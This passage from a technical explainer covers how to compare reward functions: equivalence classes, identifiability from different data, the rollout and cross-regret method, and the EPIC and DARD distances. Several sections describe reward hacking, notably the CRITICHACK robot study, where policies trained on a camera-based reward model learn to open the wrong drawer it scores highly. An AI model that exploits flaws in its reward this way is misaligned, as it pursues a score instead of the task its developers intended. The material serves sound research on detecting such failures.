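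for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under $R_1$. To build such an $R_2$, choose any $\psi$ to be the new value of each state. Then set the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short of it, by any amount.

With one prompt, $\psi$ is the top score. Scores of −50, 2.9, 3 and −1 have the same optimal policy as R1. So do scores of 1, 0, 3 and 2, although they rank the worst response second, which would matter if c became unavailable.

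Another way to describe these rewards starts from the policy. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the behavioural equivalence class of a policy as the set of reward functions under which it is optimal. They take the reward to be a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, and use a result of Ng and Russell from 2000. Let $\mu^{(s,a)}$ be the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. The policy is optimal when

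$$w \cdot \bigl(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\bigr) \ge 0$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ that the policy takes there and every alternative $b$. Each inequality cuts the space of weights in half, and the equivalence class is the region that satisfies all of them. For the policy that always answers c, there are three inequalities: c must score at least as high as a, b and d. R1, R2 and R4 satisfy them all, and R3 violates only the one for d.

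The region is a cone, because multiplying the weights by a positive number changes none of the signs. Brown and Niekum illustrate it with a grid of six white or grey cells and an optimal policy that goes around a grey cell to reach the exit. The weights in the class give both colours negative reward, with grey's low enough to make the detour from the top right corner optimal. One demonstration that starts in that corner determines the same region as the full policy, but a demonstration from elsewhere does not rule out a reward for grey at least as high as white's.

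Ties can make this notion of sameness misleading. A reward of zero everywhere belongs to every policy's class, because every policy is optimal under it, but it gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. Some non-constant rewards also cause problems, so Brown and Niekum exclude too little when they argue that optimising any reward in the class leads to no regret unless the reward is constant. Under scores of 3, 0, 3 and 0, for example, always answering c is optimal, but so is always answering a, which has a regret of 2 under R1. Skalse and Abate avoid the problem by requiring the whole set of optimal actions to match.

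### Which data determine a reward well enough?

If two reward functions would generate the same data, no amount of that data can show which one a reward model should learn, so the reward is only partially identifiable. Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions each kind of data can't distinguish, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it.

| Data | What remains open |
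|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
| Noiseless choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The same shaping, and positive scaling |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Shaping and redistribution |
| Optimal demonstrations that show every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

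All of these also fail to determine the rewards of transitions that never happen. A noisily rational demonstrator usually takes the better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, and the odds of taking a worse action fall exponentially with how much worse it is.

Noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward function than noiseless ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of annotators who prefer c to b reveals the gap between the scores of c and b. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 7 gives 99.9%, so annotators whose scores followed R1 would produce different data from annotators whose scores followed R4. Without noise, both groups would always prefer c to b, and the two rewards would be indistinguishable. Noisy comparisons of a one-step fragment with an empty one also reveal the absolute reward for that step, because the empty fragment has a return of zero.

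This advantage depends on annotators making errors in just the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If they never erred, fitting the model to their choices would push the gap between c and b towards infinity. The fitted model would have the right ranking, but the size of its gaps would depend on when training stopped rather than on anything the annotators valued.

According to Skalse and colleagues, the remaining ambiguity about the reward function is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data produces the same result in that use. By this criterion, noisily rational demonstrations are enough to recover the whole ordering of policies in the environment where they took place, since shaping and redistribution don't affect that ordering. Optimal demonstrations are enough to find an optimal policy there, but except in special cases they don't determine the ordering of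 the other policies.

Noiseless comparisons between outcomes may not even identify an optimal policy. Suppose an agent must choose between an action that always leads to b and one that leads to c or d with equal probability. The safe action is optimal under R1, but the gamble is optimal under R4. Data that only rank the outcomes can't show which reward function is right. Data on choices between gambles can, which is why they determine the reward function up to shaping and scale.

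Combining two kinds of data can leave less ambiguity about the reward function than either does alone. For example, knowing the return of every trajectory rules out redistribution but allows some shaping, while knowing the value of every action in every state rules out shaping but allows redistribution.

Real demonstrators don't follow the assumed model exactly, and some mistakes in the model are worse than others. Skalse and Abate show that a learner can misjudge how noisy a noisily rational demonstrator is and still recover the right ordering of policies, because this mistake only rescales the reward. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, the right ordering is no longer guaranteed, and even the optimal policies may be wrong.

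### What happens when the environment changes?

The two heater rewards rank all policies the same way when the heater works 80% of the time. If someone repairs the heater so that it always works, switching it on earns 1 under the reward for warming the room and 0 under the reward for failure.

A smaller repair to the heater can do more damage. Suppose a third reward function gives −2.8 when the heater warms the room and 15.2 when it fails. At 80% reliability, the average reward for turning the heater on is again 0.8. At 90%, it is −1, so the optimal policy leaves the heater off in a cold room.

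Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. For any true reward function and any two sets of transition probabilities, we can choose any average reward in the second environment for each state and action where the probabilities differ. Some reward function will have those averages and still be equivalent to the true one by redistribution in the first environment. Skalse and Abate add that for any true reward function and any change in dynamics, however small, there are pairs of reward functions that match the true one in training but come arbitrarily close to ordering policies in opposite ways after the change.

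These are worst cases, and when the dynamics change only slightly, they require extreme rewards. If the heater's reliability rises from 80% to only 81%, the third reward function still averages 0.62 for switching it on. To bring the average down to −1, a reward function that is equivalent at 80% would have to give −35.2 for success and 144.8 for failure. A reward model with a limited range can't do this, so its average reward changes little when the dynamics change little. We also can't tell from the theorems how often a learning algorithm would choose such a function from those that fit.

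Changing the discount factor causes similar trouble, because the terms in potential shaping then no longer cancel. If a designer shapes a reward for discount factor $\gamma_1$ and an agent uses $\gamma_2$, the shaping contributes

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_2^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

to the return. The sum acts as an extra reward for visiting states, and its size depends on an arbitrary potential. Take the thermostat that earns 1 for each step in the comfortable band, and shape its reward with a potential of 100 inside the band and 0 outside. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this changes nothing. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each step that ends inside the band carries an extra penalty of 5, so the best policy keeps the room out of it.

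One way to remove redistribution is to use rewards that depend only on the state and action, so there is no reward to shift between outcomes. This helps only if the true reward has that form. For example, a thermostat that earns 0.8 for switching the heater on would still earn 0.8 if the heater never worked.

A stricter standard is that two reward functions must order policies the same way under all transition dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that, with the discount factor held fixed, such reward functions can differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. A looser standard requires only that they have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 100 in every state and not pressing it gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, pressing is always optimal, whatever the transitions. This remains true if the reward for pressing is raised to 101 in one state,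 because the extra 1 per step adds at most 10 to the value of any future. But the change can affect how other policies are ordered. If two states come up equally often whatever the agent does, pressing only in the first is as good as pressing only in the second under the original reward, but better if the first is the state where the reward was raised.

### Learning from several tasks

When a person's behavior in one environment fits too many reward functions, observing them in several environments can help narrow the set. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) assume that a person brings the same private reward function $\theta$ to every task, and that each task adds a known reward of its own. For a driver, $\theta$ might cover courtesy to pedestrians and other cars, and the task reward might be for parking in a given space.

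Amin and colleagues call two private rewards behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment and with every task reward. Unlike Brown and Niekum's class, this definition compares rewards across all tasks. They prove that two rewards that depend only on the state reached are equivalent exactly when they differ by a constant. Scaling now matters, because doubling $\theta$ changes how much courtesy counts relative to parking.

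A learner that can choose the tasks can find $\theta$ quickly. Amin and colleagues set $\theta$ to zero in one reference state and build an environment in which every other state offers two actions, staying put or moving permanently to the reference state. If the person stays, $\theta$ plus the task reward is at least zero in that state, and if they leave, it is at most zero. The learner adjusts the task reward and requests another demonstration, halving the range of possible values each time. Each demonstration covers every state, so if all values of $\theta$ lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine them to within 0.01.

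A learner can rarely design the environment in which it observes people, so Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than $\varepsilon$. The learner may never identify $\theta$, since the same task could come up every time. But with $d$ unknown reward values, their algorithm makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ such mistakes, however many tasks it faces.

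## Why not train a policy on each reward model and compare the results?

Two reward models trained on different data will almost never be in the same equivalence class, so a developer choosing between them needs to know how much their differences matter. The most direct way to find out is to train a policy on each and compare how the policies behave. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, after the rollouts, or recorded runs, of the trained policies.

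### The cross-regret matrix

To compare several reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, the method takes three steps.

1. Train a policy $\pi_i$ on each $R_i$, with the same optimiser, starting policy and amount of training.
2. Run every policy and add up its rewards under every reward function. Write $J_j(\pi_i)$ for the return of policy $i$ under reward $j$.
3. Calculate how much each policy loses when another reward function is the right one:

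$$\mathrm{regret}_{ij} = J_j(\pi_j) - J_j(\pi_i)$$

The results form a cross-regret matrix. Training is usually the expensive part, and it takes only $n$ runs to fill all $n^2$ entries.

In the example with four responses, R2 adds 10 to every score in R1, R3 gives the worst response the highest score, and R4 exaggerates how good the best response is. Exact optimisation gives this matrix:

| Policy trained on | Regret under R1 | Under R2 | Under R3 | Under R4 |
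|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (always c) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R2 (always c) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R3 (always d) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| R4 (always c) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix isn't symmetric. Following R3 when R1 is right loses 3, but following R1 when R3 is right loses only 1. The columns also use different units, and the 9 is large only because R4 gives c such a high score.

Skalse and colleagues divide each regret by the gap between the best and worst returns, which removes the units, and then average the values for the two directions. The average is (3/3 + 1/3)/2, or 0.67, for R1 and R3, and zero for R1 and R4.

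A ratio of returns would be a worse way to remove the units. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the difference above instead of $1 - J_j(\pi_i)/J_j(\pi_j)$, which Wilde and colleagues used in 2020. Always answering b has a regret of 1 under both R1 and R2, but the ratio formula gives 33% under R1 and 8% under R2, only because R2's scores have a higher baseline.

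The regrets can be negative if the optimiser doesn't maximise return alone. Under KL regularisation with $\beta = 1$, the policy trained on R1 has an expected score of 2.33 under R1, while the policy trained on R4 gets 3.00. R4's larger scores outweigh the penalty, so its policy moves almost entirely to c. If we subtract each policy's penalty from its score, the policy trained on R1 does better, by 2.00 to 1.36. A developer should therefore decide in advance whether the penalty counts as part of the goal or only as a safeguard during training.

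### Policies can differ at no loss

One can measure how far apart the policies are instead of measuring their regret. Suppose the ground truth gives responses b and c the same top score, and two reward models each break the tie by 0.01, one in favour of b and the other in favour of c. Exact optimisation then produces two policies that never give the same response. The KL divergence between them is infinite, but neither has any regret.

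When a policy makes a sequence of decisions, the opposite can also happen. For example, a thermostat might have a button that permanently breaks the heater. One policy never presses it, and another presses it with a probability of 1% at each step, so their action probabilities differ by one percentage point. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the second policy spends about half of its discounted time with a broken heater. If the reward is 1 for each step with a working heater, its expected discounted return is about 50 instead of 100.

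Comparing visit frequencies would reveal this difference. The insulin example from Laidlaw and colleagues has the same structure. Because return is linear in visit frequencies, two policies' returns differ by at most the range of the rewards times half the total absolute difference in their visit frequencies. So if two policies visit each transition about equally often, neither can have much regret relative to the other.

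A large difference in visit frequencies may still be harmless, or even an improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether this kind of distance can separate good changes from bad ones. In each of four small gridworlds, it compares a safe starting policy with one trained on a flawed reward and one trained on the true reward. It scores each policy by its return under the flawed reward minus a penalty for moving away from the safe policy's visit frequencies, then checks whether any penalty weight ranks the policy trained on the true reward first.

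The policy trained on the flawed reward normally has the higher return under that reward. A penalty for distance from the safe policy can therefore reverse the order only if the policy trained on the flawed reward has also moved further away. In many of the runs, no penalty weight reversed the order. Distance from the safe policy measures how much behaviour has changed, and learning to do the task properly can change behaviour as much as exploiting the reward does.

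### Best responses, Boltzmann policies and norms

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives three measures of how far an estimated reward $\hat R$ is from the true reward $R$. The paper sums each measure over many rounds, but the versions for a single estimate and a single decision are simpler.

- The best-response distance is $R(a^*) - R(\hat a)$, where $a^*$ is the best action under $R$ and $\hat a$ is the best under $\hat R$. This is the regret under exact optimisation.
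- The second measure is the KL divergence from the Boltzmann policy for $R$ to the one for $\hat R$. A Boltzmann policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda R(a)}$, so better actions are more likely but none is impossible. Higher values of $\lambda$ make the best action more likely.
- Norms compare the scores directly, for example by the largest error on any action.

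A Boltzmann policy is the optimal policy under KL regularisation with $\beta = 1/\lambda$ and a reference policy that gives every action the same probability. With $\lambda = 1$, the example gives:

| Compared with R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| KL between Boltzmann policies | 0 | 1.58 | 0.43 |
| Largest score error | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Largest score error with equal totals | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

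The last row shifts each reward function by a constant so that every function's scores add up to the same total. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require this when they prove guarantees about norms, since a constant shift never changes behaviour.

If no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the best-response distance is at most $2\varepsilon$ and the KL divergence at most $2\lambda\varepsilon$, so a small error in the norm keeps the other two measures small. A small best-response distance doesn't guarantee that the other two are small. R4, for example, has a best-response distance of zero, although its Boltzmann policy differs from R1's and its score for c is far too high.

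A small KL divergence also limits the best-response distance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a bound proportional to the divergence, but their proof gives a bound that scales with the square root of the divergence, which is looser when the divergence is small. Suppose two actions have true scores of 0.1 and 0, and the estimate scores the second slightly higher than the first. With $\lambda = 1$, the regret is 0.1 and the KL divergence is about 0.00125. If the true gap were 0.01, the regret would be 10 times smaller, but the divergence would be 100 times smaller. A linear bound can therefore hold only with a constant that depends on the true reward.

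The KL measure can also be read as regret. A Boltzmann policy maximises expected reward plus $1/\lambda$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The divergence divided by $\lambda$ equals the other policy's shortfall on that objective. For R3, this shortfall is 1.58 at $\lambda = 1$ and 2.97 at $\lambda = 5$, and approaches the best-response distance of 3 as $\lambda$ grows.

How much an observer can learn about someone's reward depends on how that person behaves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a no-regret learner, whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. An observer can achieve a low best-response distance just by copying the learner, predicting in each round a reward of 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for all others. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is then at most 1 more than the learner's.

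Neither of the stronger measures has such a guarantee. A learner who always chooses the same action has no regret if that action is the only good one, but also if every action is equally good. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one of them, however long the observer watches.

The published proof for the KL measure has a gap, because it applies an inequality about probabilities to rewards. This step is not valid in general. For example, the scores of R1 and R2 differ by 10, but their Boltzmann policies are identical. The conclusion still holds, because the two rewards in the learner's case have different Boltzmann policies.

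A learner who approaches a Boltzmann policy reveals more, because they keep choosing every action some of the time. If they end up choosing c 64.4% of the time and b 23.7%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 1, which is the difference between the scores of c and b when $\lambda = 1$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who counts these choices eventually recovers all the scores, up to a constant.

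### Three objections to the rollout method

Gleave and colleagues object that the rollout method costs too much, rejects some good rewards and accepts some bad ones.

The EPIC paper timed the comparison of five reward functions on a very easy task, in which a simulated point moves along a line. Comparing them by training policies would take about four hours. A rough version of EPIC, the paper's proposed alternative, needs no policy training and took 17 seconds. The more precise version took nearly two hours, so much of the time saved on this task came from accepting a less precise answer. The gap is likely to be wider on hard tasks, where training takes far longer. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rules out the rollout method because of the time it takes, and instead checks how similarly two reward functions rank a set of trajectories.

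A good reward can produce a bad policy if the optimiser fails. Gleave and colleagues trained policies in a simulated maze, using nine random seeds for each reward, and measured the true return in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | Original maze | Wall moved |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | −5.19 | −6.59 |
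| Learned from the true reward values | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | −30.4 | −29.1 |

With the wall moved, policies trained on the ground truth did worse than policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons. No learned reward can match the ground truth better than the ground truth itself, so the difference must come from training. If we hadn't known which reward was true, we might have picked the wrong one.

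Comparing trained policies can miss errors in a reward model that don't affect the best available behaviour. In Gleave and colleagues' example, the user values states A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, but the learned reward gives them 2, 0 and 1. While A is reachable, both optimal policies choose it, so every entry in the cross-regret matrix is zero. If A becomes unreachable, one optimal policy chooses B and the other chooses C. Each then has a regret of 1 under the other's reward, the largest possible with those two states.

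The same problem can arise without any state becoming unreachable. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a three-by-three grid, one of which includes a cliff with a penalty of 4. When every move succeeds, both rewards lead to the same path along the middle row. If the agent sometimes slips, the top row becomes the better path under the reward with the cliff, despite a penalty of 1.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found a learned reward of this kind. It matched the true reward on the transitions it was trained on but differed substantially from it in a second gridworld. Policies trained on the learned and true rewards still earned almost identical returns in both gridworlds. But if someone added an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would lead an agent towards it, and the true return would be zero.

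Testing the policies in several environments catches some of these errors, as long as the tests include the relevant change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept the same limitation in best-response distance, which checks only the best action and so may not help much in predicting how a reward would work elsewhere.

### Testing the optimiser as well as the reward

The rollout method's dependence on the optimiser is also its main advantage. A developer who plans to use a particular training algorithm needs to know what policy it will produce, and no distance between reward functions tests this directly.

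For example, Gleave and colleagues built the "mirage" reward in the table to match the ground truth everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, which it rewards more than the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the ground truth was close to zero when they sampled transitions from random or expert behaviour, because those samples rarely included transitions near that state. Policies trained on the reward did very badly. Adding more varied behaviour to the sample corrected the distance, but training policies had revealed the problem without the need to choose a sample.

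The test works only if the policy is a new one. The reward in the table that came from demonstrations was learned alongside a policy that got a return of −5.43 in the original maze, about as good as a policy trained on the ground truth. New policies trained on the finished reward got −27.3. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, study such failures in rewards learned from preferences and find that their severity can depend on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories in its data. They argue that researchers should retrain policies from scratch more often when evaluating rewards.

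The amount of training should also match the intended use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that corrected rewards for traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic policy all produced near-optimal policies from new random seeds. But the insulin policy got worse with much longer training. The ranking of two reward models can also flip during training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a language model trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542.

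Gleave and colleagues themselves recommend reporting EPIC distance in addition to results from trained policies.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the rollout method to reward models that judge a robot's work from camera images. In their main task, a simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and some failed attempts open the upper drawer instead. They trained policies on two published reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, and on the simulator's own measure of task completion. They then sorted the results by how the drawers had actually moved, information the reward models couldn't access.

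| Reward used for training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer about 9 percentage points more often than those trained on task completion (95% interval roughly 5 to 13). They succeeded 3.7 points less often, and the 95% interval for that gap just reaches zero, so a developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that Robometer works. If the ground truth counts only successes, opening the wrong drawer is scored as no worse than doing nothing, and the regret doesn't reflect the most important difference between the policies.

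The results were similar on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

Robometer had looked accurate before training. On the starting policy's attempts, it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. However, only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, and it scored a success above one of those just 54% of the time, barely better than chance. For the other 352 failures, the figure was 91%. Most of these were easy to recognise because the robot had made little progress, and they raised the overall figure because there were so many of them.

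Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exponential reweighting that KL regularisation produces. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the starting policy's overall average. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so wrong-drawer failures were likely to become more common along with successes.

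This suggests a test that needs no training. A developer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes, and checks whether the harmful ones score higher than the outcomes they would replace. In a second task, where the robot had to stack a particular cube, wrong-cube stacks mostly replaced correct ones. In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong-cube stacks an average of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, and training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the test predicted no increase, and wrong-cube stacks fell from 18% to zero.

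The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy network, and they had made seven of those predictions before training. The test took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. They also used the test to check a repair that moves the other objects back to their starting positions in the simulator before Robometer scores the images. With this repair, wrong-drawer failures rose only from 14% to 16%, about as much as with task completion.

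But someone has to know which failure to look for before running the test. The test also relies on the starting policy's existing behaviour, but Luo and colleagues note that fine-tuning a whole network can also create new behaviour.

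## How can induced behaviour be compared without training a policy?

Potential shaping and positive scaling change a reward function's values without changing how it ranks policies. If we remove their effects from two reward functions, any remaining difference could affect behaviour. Gleave and colleagues used this idea to build the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. It requires a set of transitions and a way to look up both rewards for any transition, but no trained policies.

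### Removing potential shaping

EPIC starts with canonicalisation, which turns every shaped version of a reward function into the same function. Choose one distribution over states and another over actions, and draw two states $S$ and $S'$ and an action $A$ independently from them. The canonical form of $R$ is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

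The three terms in the expectation cancel the $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ that shaping adds.

- The term $-R(s,A,S')$ subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$. Shaping lowers that average by $\Phi(s)$, so subtracting it puts $\Phi(s)$ back.
- The term $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$. Shaping lowers this by $\gamma\Phi(s')$, which cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the original reward.
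- The first two terms leave behind a constant, $\gamma^2 - \gamma$ times the average potential. The term $-\gamma R(S,A,S')$ removes it.

Take the thermostat reward shaped with a potential of 100 inside the comfortable band and 0 outside, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the averages give both states equal weight, the results are:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
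| Inside to inside | 1 | −9 | 0.5 |
| Outside to inside | 1 | 91 | 0.5 |
| Inside to outside | 0 | −100 | −0.5 |
| Outside to outside | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the first step, the average shaped reward for leaving the inside state is −54.5, and the average over all steps is −4.5. The canonical value is therefore −9 − 49.05 + 54.5 + 4.05 = 0.5.

### The Pearson distance

The second step compares the canonical forms by their correlation $\rho$ over a coverage distribution of transitions:

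$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This Pearson distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because it multiplies the canonical form by the same number and leaves the correlation the same. For the two thermostat rewards, the distance is 0.40 without canonicalisation and 0 with it.

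The square root makes the triangle inequality hold. If we rescale both sets of values to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, $D$ is half the root mean square difference between them.

In the example with one prompt and four responses, canonicalisation only shifts all the scores by the same amount. Such shifts don't change correlations, so we can calculate the distances directly from the scores.

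| Distance from R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probabilities as coverage | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| All four responses equally likely | 0 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Regret under exact optimisation | 0 | 3 | 0 |

When responses are weighted by their reference probabilities, R3 is only slightly further from R1 than R4 is, although only R3 leads to any regret. Uniform coverage separates R3 from R4 clearly, because it gives response d a weight of 25% instead of 1%.

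### The regret bound

Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be optimal policies for $R_A$ and $R_B$. For environments with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues state the bound

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert\, D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert$ is the root mean square of $R_A$ over the coverage distribution. $K$ is the price of poor coverage. It is a number large enough that neither policy, at any time step, makes any transition with more than $K$ times its probability in the coverage distribution. If a policy makes a transition half the time and the coverage distribution gives it a probability of 1%, $K$ must be at least 50. If the coverage distribution leaves the transition out, no finite $K$ exists and the bound doesn't apply.

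The factor of 16 comes from three steps in the proof. Once both canonical rewards are standardised, the regret is at most $2K/(1-\gamma)$ times the average gap between them. That gap is at most twice the EPIC distance. Converting back to the original units multiplies the result by at most $4\lVert R_A\rVert$, because the canonical form has four terms. This last step assumes that the coverage distribution draws states, actions and next states independently. Skalse and colleagues later found that EPIC is not sound in general, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee low regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

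For R1 and R3, the bound is about 740 with the reference probabilities and about 93 with uniform coverage. Regret can't exceed 3 here, so neither bound is informative. Uniform coverage gives the smaller bound, even though its distance is three times as large, because $K$ falls from 100 to 4.

A uniform coverage distribution keeps $K$ at or below the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 states and four actions, that is 40,000. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, because including implausible ones makes $K$ larger than necessary. They also extend the result to continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards change smoothly.

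The canonical form doesn't depend on how the environment works, so the same distance can be used in a bound for an environment nobody has tested. For example, the EPIC distance is 0.27 between the two grid rewards that lead to the same path until the agent starts to slip.

There is no matching lower bound on regret. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, and the reward depends only on the state reached, every policy earns the same return, so regret is zero however far apart the reward functions are.

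### How EPIC compares with two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines they devised. Episode return correlation (ERC) adds up each reward function's values over whole episodes and takes the Pearson distance between the totals. Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) searches all shaped and rescaled versions of one reward function for the one closest to the other, then divides the remaining gap by the gap that an all-zero reward would leave.

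ERC is unreliable when episodes start in different states. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each episode's return, so adding the same large potential to both reward functions can push the correlation towards 1, however different the functions were, and adding opposite potentials can push it towards −1. NPEC depends on a gradient descent search that may not find the closest version, and its value can change depending on which function comes first.

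In the task where a point moves along a line, EPIC gave distances below 0.001 for two pairs of equivalent rewards. For one of these pairs, NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56. The NPEC comparisons took over eight hours and still had 95% confidence intervals up to 0.32 wide. The rough version of EPIC, which took seconds, had intervals no wider than 0.023.

ERC was better than EPIC at reflecting whether two rewards encouraged movement in the same direction. For a simulated one-legged robot, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any reward for running and any reward for backflips, while ERC gave smaller distances when the two rewards encouraged movement in the same direction.

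The main test used the simulated maze in which the rollout method had produced misleading results. Gleave and colleagues measured each reward's distance from the ground truth on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then compared these distances with the true returns of newly trained policies.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return |
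|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order in every column. The first demonstration-based reward is between five and eight times as far from the ground truth as the comparison-based one under all three distributions. With NPEC, it is 96 times as far under the random policy but only twice as far under the expert. With ERC, the ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5.

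Low EPIC distances were also associated with high returns when the wall moved, and distance and regret fell together as the reward models learned. But the experiment included only four learned rewards, two clearly good and two clearly bad, so it can't show whether EPIC would correctly rank reward models of similar quality. With the wall moved, policies trained on the comparison-based reward did better than those trained on the reward learned from true values, even though the comparison-based reward had the larger EPIC distance.

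Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately poor coverage distributions. One kept the agent in a tiny square away from the goal, which raised the distance for the reward learned from true values from 0.036 to 0.71, above that of the comparison-based reward. Another used a policy that heads for the wrong corner, and the two demonstration-based rewards swapped places in the ranking. The other two distributions did not change the ranking. The mirage reward, which is wrong only near one rarely visited state, had a distance below 0.05 under all four.

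When there is no ground truth, Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering reward models by distance and trusting larger clusters more, since several methods arrived at similar answers. This works less well if the methods share data or assumptions, because they may make the same mistakes.

### Impossible transitions

EPIC averages over pairs of states drawn independently, so its averages include transitions that can't happen. In a 10 by 10 grid where each of four actions moves the agent one cell, only 400 of the 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state can occur. The other 99% would require the agent to teleport or move in the wrong direction.

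This is harmless if the reward function is accurate for every combination. But a reward model learned from real movement was never trained on a robot teleporting across a room, so its score for that transition may be arbitrary. One wrong score has little effect. With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 10 on one transition changes the correction terms by at most about 0.025. Errors across most of the impossible transitions can change them by much more.

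Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose a distance that mostly avoids such transitions, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, to choose the states in the averages:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\bigr]$$

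Here $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The first two terms in the expectation cancel the potentials of $s$ and $s'$, as in EPIC, but leave the average potentials of $S'$ and $S''$. The last term cancels these using the reward for a jump from $S'$ to $S''$. That jump may be impossible, but on the grid it covers at most three steps, whereas EPIC might use a jump between opposite corners. DARD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

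Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on a navigation task with moving balls as obstacles and on a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. The results reported here use transitions from a random policy for both tasks.

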